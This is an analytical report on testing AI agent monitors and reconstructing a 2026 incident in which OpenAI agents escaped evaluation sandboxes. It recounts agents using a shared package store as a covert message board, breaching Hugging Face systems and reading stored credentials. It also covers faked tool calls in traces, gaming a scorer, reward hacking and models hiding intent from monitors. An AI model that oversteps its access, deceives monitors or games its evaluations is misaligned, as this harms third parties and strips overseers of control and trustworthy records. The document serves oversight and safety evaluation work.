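Even an effective safeguard has to be switched on where it is needed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, based on later tests, the company's production safeguards at the time would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face. But the attack began in an internal evaluation, and OpenAI acknowledged in October that its monitors for misaligned behaviour had not been active there, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*.

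### Coverage, detection, response and decision

A monitor stops a harmful action only if it covers the session, detects the action and alerts somebody in time, and that person then makes the right decision. Suppose a monitor covers 90% of harmful actions and detects 80% of those it covers. Staff receive 90% of the resulting alerts in time and decide correctly in 95% of those cases. They therefore stop 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 62%, of harmful actions. An operator should publish all four numbers, because any one of them alone would make the monitor look more effective than it is.

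In August 2026, OpenAI set out a new standard that requires monitoring of all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, use tools. For Astra, the standard extends to every use of the model with tools. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

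OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This is a sensible default because the teams don't have to settle a debate about a doubtful case before pausing the activity.

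But the targets leave two gaps. The first period starts only when monitoring flags an action, so an action it misses has no deadline. The two periods also add up to an hour, which can be too long. In July, OpenAI described a model that took about an hour to get around a restriction and post its results on a public site. The company quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and later used it.

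In October, The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported that monitoring now also covers all internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, also from October, described a real case from September in which a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

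| Part | August standard | Added by the October reports |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | RL training and evaluations with tools from Sol's level upwards, and all tool use by Astra | All internal Codex traffic |
| Detection | No detection rate or false-alarm rate | An alert in a replay of the July incident |
| Response time | Two 30-minute targets, but no achieved times | 15 minutes to the flag and three more to human review, in one real case |
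| Correct decision | A rule to pause when in doubt, but no results | A pause in frontier RL training after the same case |

The September case is good evidence about response time because nobody staged it. But it is only one case, and OpenAI can measure its response time only for breaches it knows about.

Response time also depends on how often the monitor checks the agent. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that, for frontier RL runs and internal Codex traffic, a reviewing model checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. If the agent breaks a rule in the first ten minutes of a three-hour turn, the check could come almost three hours later. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

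OpenAI's estimated 20% overhead applies only to the model activity it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose how much of its total compute that activity accounts for. If OpenAI monitors half of the compute it uses to run models, the overhead is about 10% of all the compute used to run them.

### Whether a failure would show in the log

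Following a logging standard does not guarantee that a log will show what went wrong. Holeman, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) tested this for ordinary computer security in *Beyond Collection*. They ran 50 known attacks on vulnerable programs in isolated containers. Each attack entered the system, ran the attacker's commands, and opened a connection back to the attacker. They then compared the raw records with logs containing the fields that three common standards require.

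The raw records contained 743 clues to the attacks. The standards kept between 57% and 63% of them. All three standards gave clear evidence of the entry in 26% of attacks, of the commands in 76%, and of the outgoing connection in 90%. Only 20% of the 50 attacks were clearly visible in all three phases.

Security staff might still have noticed the other 80%, since one clear clue can be enough to raise an alarm. But an investigator would often see that an attack had succeeded without seeing how it began, and finding the cause is the first step in correcting it. For 27 of the 40 attacks on web services, the evidence of entry was in the contents of submitted requests. The standards leave those contents out, partly to protect privacy.

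None of the attacks involved an AI agent, and the attackers made no effort to hide. Holeman and colleagues also tested only required fields, so a company that fills in optional ones could do better. The method would still work well for an agent. The operator could reproduce a known failure in a sandbox and give only the resulting log to an investigator who doesn't know what happened. If the investigator can't find the deleted invoices or the instruction that led to the deletion, the log needs more fields.

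### Replaying past incidents

An operator can test the correction itself in several ways, and each has a different blind spot.

| Test | In the invoice case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Give the corrected agent the same request and a copy of the same folder | Failures that have never happened, or that nobody noticed |
| Planted test events | Hide invoices among temporary files in a test account | Failures the testers did not imagine, and good behaviour that lasts only as long as the test |
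| Random review of traces | Have experts inspect clean-up sessions chosen by chance | Very rare failures, and harm that leaves no sign in the trace |
| Comparison with a group or period without the change | Run the old and corrected versions on the same tasks | Very rare failures, and faults that both versions share |

OpenAI's July account of its long-running model includes a replay. After pausing internal use of the model, the company trained it to remember its instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that examines the session as a whole instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

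OpenAI then replayed "a small set" of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model connected to other machines without a good reason and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command happened to time out and caused no harm. An assessor who rated the attempt instead of the result might have judged that case more severe.

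The replay is reasonable evidence that the new safeguards were better than the old ones on these cases, but weak evidence of how often the new ones fail, because OpenAI chose the cases, rated the misses itself and published no counts. The new safeguards also came after these failures, so they should do better on them than on new ones. After restoring limited access, OpenAI observed no serious circumvention for several weeks, but that observation depends partly on the monitor being tested.

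OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same action again, because its choices vary and the environment was not reconstructed perfectly. This makes it easy to miscount the results. Suppose an operator runs 50 replays, the agent misbehaves in 20 of them, and the monitor catches 18. The detection rate is 18/20, or 90%. Counting the 30 replays without misbehavior as successes would raise it to 96%, even though they did not test detection.

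Feeding the recorded actions to the monitor avoids this problem. OpenAI did this in October with the actions recorded in the July incident. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has been published. Replaying a recording also cannot show whether the people who received the alert would have understood it and stopped the run.

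### Planting test events

A planted event is a situation for which the testers know the right response. They can test the agent by offering it a forbidden shortcut, or test the monitor and the people who work with it by adding a staged violation to the records they watch. For example, a company could insert a harmless imitation of a serious breach at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without telling the staff on call, and measure how long they take to pause the run. Repeating this every month at random times would give some evidence of operating effectiveness.

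*Path to Astra* describes a test of the agent in which OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July incident and added targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Because both models had the same tasks and targets, the difference is good evidence that Astra was less inclined to attack without permission. OpenAI warns that the figures do not describe normal use.

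Models may recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In a recent OpenAI study, models that reasoned a lot about how they might be evaluated respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production. Planted events therefore seem more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

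Testers can use models to look for weaknesses they might not think of themselves. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet or break through other boundaries around its research systems. If the models fail, this is evidence that the boundaries hold against attackers of that strength, so the operator has to repeat the test when a stronger model arrives.

### How many clean trials are enough

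Astra's clean record in the planted tests means little without the number of tests, which *Path to Astra* does not give. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n, when that rate is small. After 300 such trials, the bound is about 1%. An agent that deletes invoices in one of every 100 such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300.

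The same formula gives the chance of seeing at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions.

| Trials or reviewed traces | Upper bound on the failure rate if all are clean | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

If a failure occurs in about one of every 10,000 sessions, a service with a million sessions a day would have about 100 failures daily. A reviewer would need to inspect about 30,000 random traces to be 95% sure of seeing one. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, or about a month for 15 people.

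These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer misses half of them, the number of traces needed doubles to 60,000. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Replaying ten incidents 30 times each gives 300 trials but only ten situations, which are too few to support a bound of 1% for all the situations customers create.

### Reviewing traces at random

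Reviewing a random sample of sessions can find failures that nobody thought to test for, and it is the best way to estimate what a monitor misses. Reviewing only the sessions the monitor flagged shows how many of its alarms are false, but shows nothing about the violations it missed.

According to NDTV Profit, detectors of internal activity in OpenAI's system first screen some of the traffic, and a random 5% of what they clear gets further review. Frontier RL runs and internal Codex traffic skip this screen and go straight to the reviewing model.

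Suppose the screen clears a million sessions. The 5% sample contains 50,000 of them, and further review finds four violations. The best estimate for the whole million is 4/0.05, or 80. If the further review catches only half of the violations, the estimate rises to 160. The operator can measure the share it catches by having people examine some of the sessions that the reviewing model cleared, or by planting known violations in the sample.

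A model can read far more traces than people can, but it may miss the same things as the monitor it is checking. A trace may also look harmless when the result is harmful. In the invoice case, an expert would have to open the folder to learn that the deleted files were invoices.

### Comparing with and without the change

After a correction, failures can fall for unrelated reasons. Suppose a company corrects its reward code, and wrongful deletions drop from 30 to 18 per 100,000 clean-up sessions in a month. In a comparison group that still has the old reward code, they drop from 30 to 20 because a new version of the harness warns users before deletions. The correction then accounts for only about two of the 12 fewer deletions per 100,000 sessions. Without the comparison group, the company would credit the correction with all 12.

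The company can hardly leave customers with an agent it knows is faulty, so it should run the faulty and corrected versions on copies of past tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a similar comparison between two models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. The sample is large and realistic, and using the same kind of tasks for both models rules out many other explanations for the difference.

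But flags count only what a monitor notices, and the same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. If Sol committed 100 violations and the monitor caught 90, while Astra committed 60 and the monitor caught 45, flags would fall by half but violations by only 40%. OpenAI found this evasion mainly in tests that instructed Astra to avoid detection, and Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests. Much of the improvement is therefore probably real. Checking the effects on files and systems in a sample of the 54,000 tasks would show how much of it is.

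Comparisons need very large samples to measure rare harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a correction halved a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 470,000 sessions in each group. In a live comparison, if the company trains the next checkpoint on sessions from both groups, each version starts to learn from the other's behaviour. The company would have to train the two versions separately, or finish the comparison before using any of its sessions for training.

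### Why results go out of date

Each of these tests gives evidence about a particular version. Suppose the company runs 30 trials on every checkpoint and sees no failures in ten releases, which span about two days. If the failure rate stayed the same throughout, the 300 trials together put an upper bound of 1% on it. The newest checkpoint's 30 trials alone give a bound of about 10%. Its true rate is probably much lower if the model has changed little, but that is one of the things the company is trying to find out.

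Test results stay valid longer for a safeguard that works the same way whichever model is running. If the tool gateway refuses every deletion outside temporary folders, regardless of which model requests it, the company's tests of the gateway remain valid until somebody changes the gateway, its settings or the tools behind it. A new checkpoint might still find a route around the gateway, so the company has to keep checking for actions that never passed through it. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning or internal activity needs new tests much more often, because an update to the weights can change what the monitor reads. This is a good reason to put the most important limits outside the model.

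The operator can also look for a trend. During RL training, OpenAI tracks flags for misaligned behaviour from step to step to find regressions and help decide whether to continue. A slow rise over 20 checkpoints can be visible even when each checkpoint has too few trials to judge on its own. For the corrected reward code, the company should repeat the planted test at every release and review a larger random sample after 30 and 90 days. By then the model will have gone through hundreds of updates, any of which could have brought the habit back.

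### Keeping evidence out of training

An operator might want to reward the agent for not setting off the monitor's alarms. This can improve the agent's behaviour, but it can also make its misbehaviour harder to detect, and the number of alarms falls in either case.

Suppose an agent makes 100 wrongful deletions a month and the monitor catches 90. The company then trains the agent to avoid alarms. A month later, the agent makes 40 wrongful deletions, mostly of a kind the monitor doesn't detect, and the monitor catches four. Alarms have fallen by 96%, but the number of unnoticed deletions has risen from 10 to 36.

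The risk is greatest when the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning. According to Fortune, research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual motives. Rewarding a model for harmless-looking reasoning could make that reasoning even less informative. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend hiding the step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

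Verdicts can also affect training indirectly. Dropping every flagged session from the training data would recreate the gap that led Composer to learn to make broken tool calls, because training would never penalize detected violations. Choosing between checkpoints by their alarm counts has the same effect, but weaker.

The other danger is training on the test set. A model that has seen a planted event, or the correct answer to it, may pass without having learned anything general. This can happen by accident in a loop, because the harness records test sessions along with everything else. OpenAI had a related worry about ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known security flaws into attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen some of the material before, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

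OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several methods for evaluating the company's monitors, including recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. These tests stay informative only while some of the cases remain unknown to the people and programs that tune the monitor and train the model. An operator could divide its cases into a working set that engineers use freely, a release set for deciding whether to release a checkpoint, and a sealed set for occasional checks. A team that trains no models should hold the sealed set and log each use. Once engineers have studied a sealed case to repair a failure, the team should move it to the working set and replace it with a new case.

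Incidents held back for testing can't be used for training, and real incidents are some of the best training material. OpenAI found that improving its models on tests derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in production. With 20 incidents, a company might train on 12 and keep eight for testing. It should keep incidents with the same cause in the same group, since training on one of two nearly identical incidents teaches the model the answer to the other. If the company has had only one serious incident, it will probably have to use that incident for the correction and write new variations of it for the test.

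## How the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident was reconstructed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Both companies had extensive records of the break-in, but OpenAI did not realise until a week after the attack ended that its own agents were probably responsible.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the safeguards that stop its products from helping with cyberattacks. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory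 could reach the internet, and many sandboxes shared the same login to it.

### From a note in May to the attack in July

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in an RL training run needed a file it could not get. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board.

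On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator privileges on Artifactory. The next day, a security monitor flagged scanning of the research network. On-call staff traced the scanning to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which cleared the message board, and resumed its evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents regained internet access and started a new board. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process its datasets, and copied four private code repositories.

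| Date | Record | Who could see it | Who read it at the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents' notes and training traces | OpenAI, and agents using Artifactory | An internal team, by late May | None reported |
| 27 June | Alert about network scanning | OpenAI | Staff on call | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | Outage alert and an unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI | Incident responders | Rebuild Artifactory, then resume evaluations |
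| 8–13 July | Agents' traces and messages | OpenAI, and agents using the board | No person, as far as OpenAI reports | None |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security data | Hugging Face | Its security team | Cut off the agents on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Everyone | OpenAI | Ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | OpenAI | Incident responders | Stop the evaluation |
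| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI, with matching records at Hugging Face | Both companies | Treat the two investigations as one |

The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys and gained control of a research cluster. 27 June was a Saturday, and 5 and 19 July were Sundays. OpenAI doesn't connect its decisions with weekend staffing, but a reviewer should check who was on duty and what they were allowed to stop.

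### How OpenAI learned of its role

According to Willison, a programmer who wrote up OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI saw the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials.

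According to OpenAI's technical report, responders investigating the alert of 19 July examined files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which the report calls Organization 1. They found Hugging Face credentials there and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory, which was stronger evidence than the credentials alone.

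OpenAI was therefore already investigating its own agents when it made the call but did not yet know that they had attacked Hugging Face. The two companies had also been in contact on 17 July. If they had compared account names and network names then, they might have found the connection before the agents took control of OpenAI's research cluster. It is unclear whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised the network name by that date.

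### Evidence that went unused, and evidence that is missing

OpenAI had enough evidence to act before the attack. An internal team had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, and the staff on call had found the board again on 27 June. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident on 5 July were not aware of the board or of the significance of the agents' messages. They therefore closed the security holes they knew about and let the evaluations resume. OpenAI admits that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

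Stopping the run on 27 June would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched on or after 7 July. The more serious failure was that the people who approved the restart did not learn what the on-call staff knew. OpenAI has not published who made the decision on 27 June, why they made it, or whether they had the authority to stop the run, so outsiders cannot tell whether poor judgement or poor procedure was to blame.

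OpenAI could have seen warning signs in two other records. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board. The other record was the agents' written reasoning. One agent that was attacking Hugging Face wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI was not running its monitors of such reasoning on these evaluations, so nobody was looking at this evidence.

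The records used in the later investigation had other gaps. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that most of the traces they received were missing a small part of the agent's activity. One cause was that resetting an agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, could erase the most recent part of its trace. The traces also had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

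They also could not explain why so many agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including all eleven that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. They suspect an outside process shut the agents down. OpenAI's technical report does not mention the stoppage, which may have slowed the attack more than any decision OpenAI made that week.

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 traces contained tool calls that agents had faked, so the trace showed one command while the system ran another. All the faked calls that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would be harder to find. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked calls in traces OpenAI supplied, unless its graders and monitors use a different log, and OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy.

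### Whether the behaviour passed through weights or files

Agents in the July evaluation repeated behaviour that had appeared in training two months earlier. They could have learned it during training, which would mean it was stored in the model's weights, or read about it in files left by earlier agents. The reports contain evidence of both, but at different times.

Training more likely influenced the July attack through the model's weights than through old messages, because the rebuild on 6 July had cleared the board before the new agents could read it. According to OpenAI, the agents that started using Artifactory for messages again came from a model trained while the earlier board was in use. Wijk and colleagues found that the agent that started July's main board did not know about another board started about five hours earlier. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that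 it could create folders and choose their names, and realised that other agents could read them.

OpenAI also reviewed traces from a training run that contributed to this model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Agents also probed the systems around them more often, and some earned rewards for it. For example, one agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score.

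This evidence doesn't prove that training caused the behaviour in July. Agents with an impossible task and a shared service might have used the service as a message board anyway. As in the ROME case, running the same tasks on a checkpoint from before the training would help settle this. OpenAI has not published such a test, and the behaviour's origin in training was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation. Some old messages may also have survived the rebuild. OpenAI's list of events mentions agents exchanging messages on a "second Artifactory instance" on 17 June, and it's unclear whether OpenAI cleared it too.

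At other times, files clearly carried information between agents. An agent in the evaluation of 26 June found a message board already in use. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. The second model could have learned those keys through its weights only if OpenAI had trained it on them, and nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI did. Within the July runs, the attack also spread from agent to agent through the board, including to some running GPT-5.6 Sol.

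An operator needs different lineage records for the two routes. For the weights, each checkpoint's record should list the training runs behind it, the sessions in which agents broke a rule, and the reward each session earned. If OpenAI had attached the late-May observation to the training run, anyone who later tested a checkpoint from that run could have seen the warning. The operator also needs to trace the links forward to every related model. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with this family of models by 23 July, but it found another checkpoint still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A complete list of descendants would have included that checkpoint.

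The operator has to record which session wrote each file and which sessions later read it, with a hash of the contents. The lineage graph then needs a direct link from the session that wrote the file to each session that read it, because a file can pass information between models that share no training. This is difficult when many agents share a login, because the service's own log doesn't show which agent did what. Wijk and colleagues had to match messages with traces to find out which agents had written and read them.

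A model's files and its learned behavior also need separate remedies: deleting the files and withdrawing the model. In early July, OpenAI cleared the board but kept using a model that had trained while the board was active. After 20 July, it withdrew the model and cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory.

### Three investigations of one attack

Hugging Face was the first to publish, although it knew the least about the attacker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system searching the company's security data for anomalies detected the intrusion. Hugging Face then used other models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack logs because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model running on its own computers.

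In late July, Hugging Face published a fuller timeline. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face reconstructed from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. Hugging Face could see from these logs what the agents did, but had to infer why. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that people were still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agents had left their sandbox.

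OpenAI's 38-page technical report, published on 26 August, is the broadest account, covering events from the first file an agent wrote on Artifactory in April to the shutdowns in late July. Only OpenAI could examine the training runs. But it was also investigating its own conduct, and its report has far more detail about the agents' actions than about its employees' decisions. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings.

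Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published a 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These figures cannot be checked against Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions because they measure different things.

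| Investigation | Evidence | Period | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 recovered actions | 9–13 July | Had to infer the agents' aims, and could not see OpenAI's systems |
| OpenAI | Its own logs, traces and training runs | April to late July | Investigated itself, and published little about who decided what |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 traces, and over 70,000 messages and files | Mostly 7–13 July | OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could redact the report |

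Wijk and colleagues learned much more once OpenAI gave them more traces. For their first two visits, they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied almost 1,200 traces of agents that had used the board. From 100 randomly chosen messages, they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. They at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

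OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators. The dates and questions they agreed with OpenAI excluded the training runs, the company's response and its planned corrections. The investigation therefore provided independent evidence about the agents, but not about OpenAI's management.

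Another weakness is that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Many traces ran to millions of tokens, so people could not have read them all in the time available. The model sometimes missed data, invented differences or described malicious actions too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

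### Which early statements changed

The biggest revision concerns the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote in its first public account, on 21 July, that the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Hugging Face gave a similar explanation in its timeline, but in a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it made clear that it was inferring the motive.

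Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. But OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. OpenAI's August post accepts much of this account, but its technical report, published the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

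OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. On 21 July it called it a "pre-release model", but a week later it said the model was an internal research prototype never intended for release. In the same update, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services during the incident, and said that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. That may be accurate, but according to the August report, the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July ran a model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release.

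The two August reports also differ on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found. OpenAI writes that the agent found 14 valid ones on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues write that it quickly found two that worked. Both numbers could be right if the agent tested two before the others, but neither report confirms this.

### Criticism of OpenAI's response

Many critics thought OpenAI disclosed too little, too late. Fortune reported on 24 July that OpenAI had responded to AI executives' calls for more details by saying it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also wrote that he had asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing resources for cyber defence.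 A few days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' publications.

OpenAI published the promised report about a month later. In the meantime, it disclosed the events of May and June in its Black Hat talk. Fortune criticised this because companies usually publish such information in writing. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, defended the talk, saying the incident was complex and its lessons were worth sharing.

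According to OpenAI's technical report, the company told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that OpenAI models were responsible. Tom's Hardware put the delay at ten days and criticised OpenAI for it. The evidence suggests OpenAI told Hugging Face soon after linking its models to the attack, so its main fault was failing to notice the attack.

The security expert Marcus Hutchins criticized the tone of the first announcement, calling it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. The post did describe the models' abilities at length, but it also listed corrective steps. In August, OpenAI wrote more plainly that the incident "should never have occurred".

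None of this settles legal responsibility. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint when OpenAI came forward. Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent may matter in a criminal case, but it doesn't determine who should pay for the damage.

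### The corrective plan and the evidence so far

OpenAI's plan has four parts. First, the company is isolating its research systems more strictly, with two independent layers of network controls around risky work and no route to the internet through shared services. Second, it is extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. Third, it is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. The fourth part is a new incident procedure, which should define when staff must escalate a warning, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

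Monitoring has the best evidence, from OpenAI's replay of the July records and from a real escape that monitoring caught in September. But the September case is also evidence against the isolation, because a model in training had again reached the internet. A few weeks earlier, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' warnings that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

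The evidence about training is encouraging but indirect. Astra did much better than Sol in OpenAI's planted tests, but OpenAI had begun developing many of its training methods long before the incident, so the comparison cannot show how much the corrective plan contributed. OpenAI also found that its production instructions and harness could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely during ExploitGym. These protections are useful in its products, but an evaluation of a model's maximum abilities may have to run without some of them.

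OpenAI has published no comparable test of the new incident procedure, and no independent test of the plan as a whole appears to be public. The quick response in September is a good sign, but that alert was about an escape to the internet, which is hard to dismiss. The alert of 27 June was more ambiguous, and the staff who handled it already understood much of what the agents were doing. OpenAI could test the procedure by giving similar alerts to staff who don't know the outcome and measuring how often they stop the run and tell the people who would approve a restart.

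## Independent audits, and the laws and standards behind them

OpenAI could run such a drill carefully and still convince few outsiders, because it would choose the alerts, grade its own staff and decide what to publish. In an independent audit, an outside auditor makes those choices, compares the evidence with criteria set in advance, and gives an opinion that customers, regulators or the public can rely on.

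Many outside tests of AI models are not audits in this sense. METR wrote that nobody should consider its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit. Its confidentiality agreements gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would influence the release.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

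Companies pay the accountants who audit their books, so a fee alone does not disqualify an auditor, but the conflict of interest is worse when the auditor has other business with the company to lose. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

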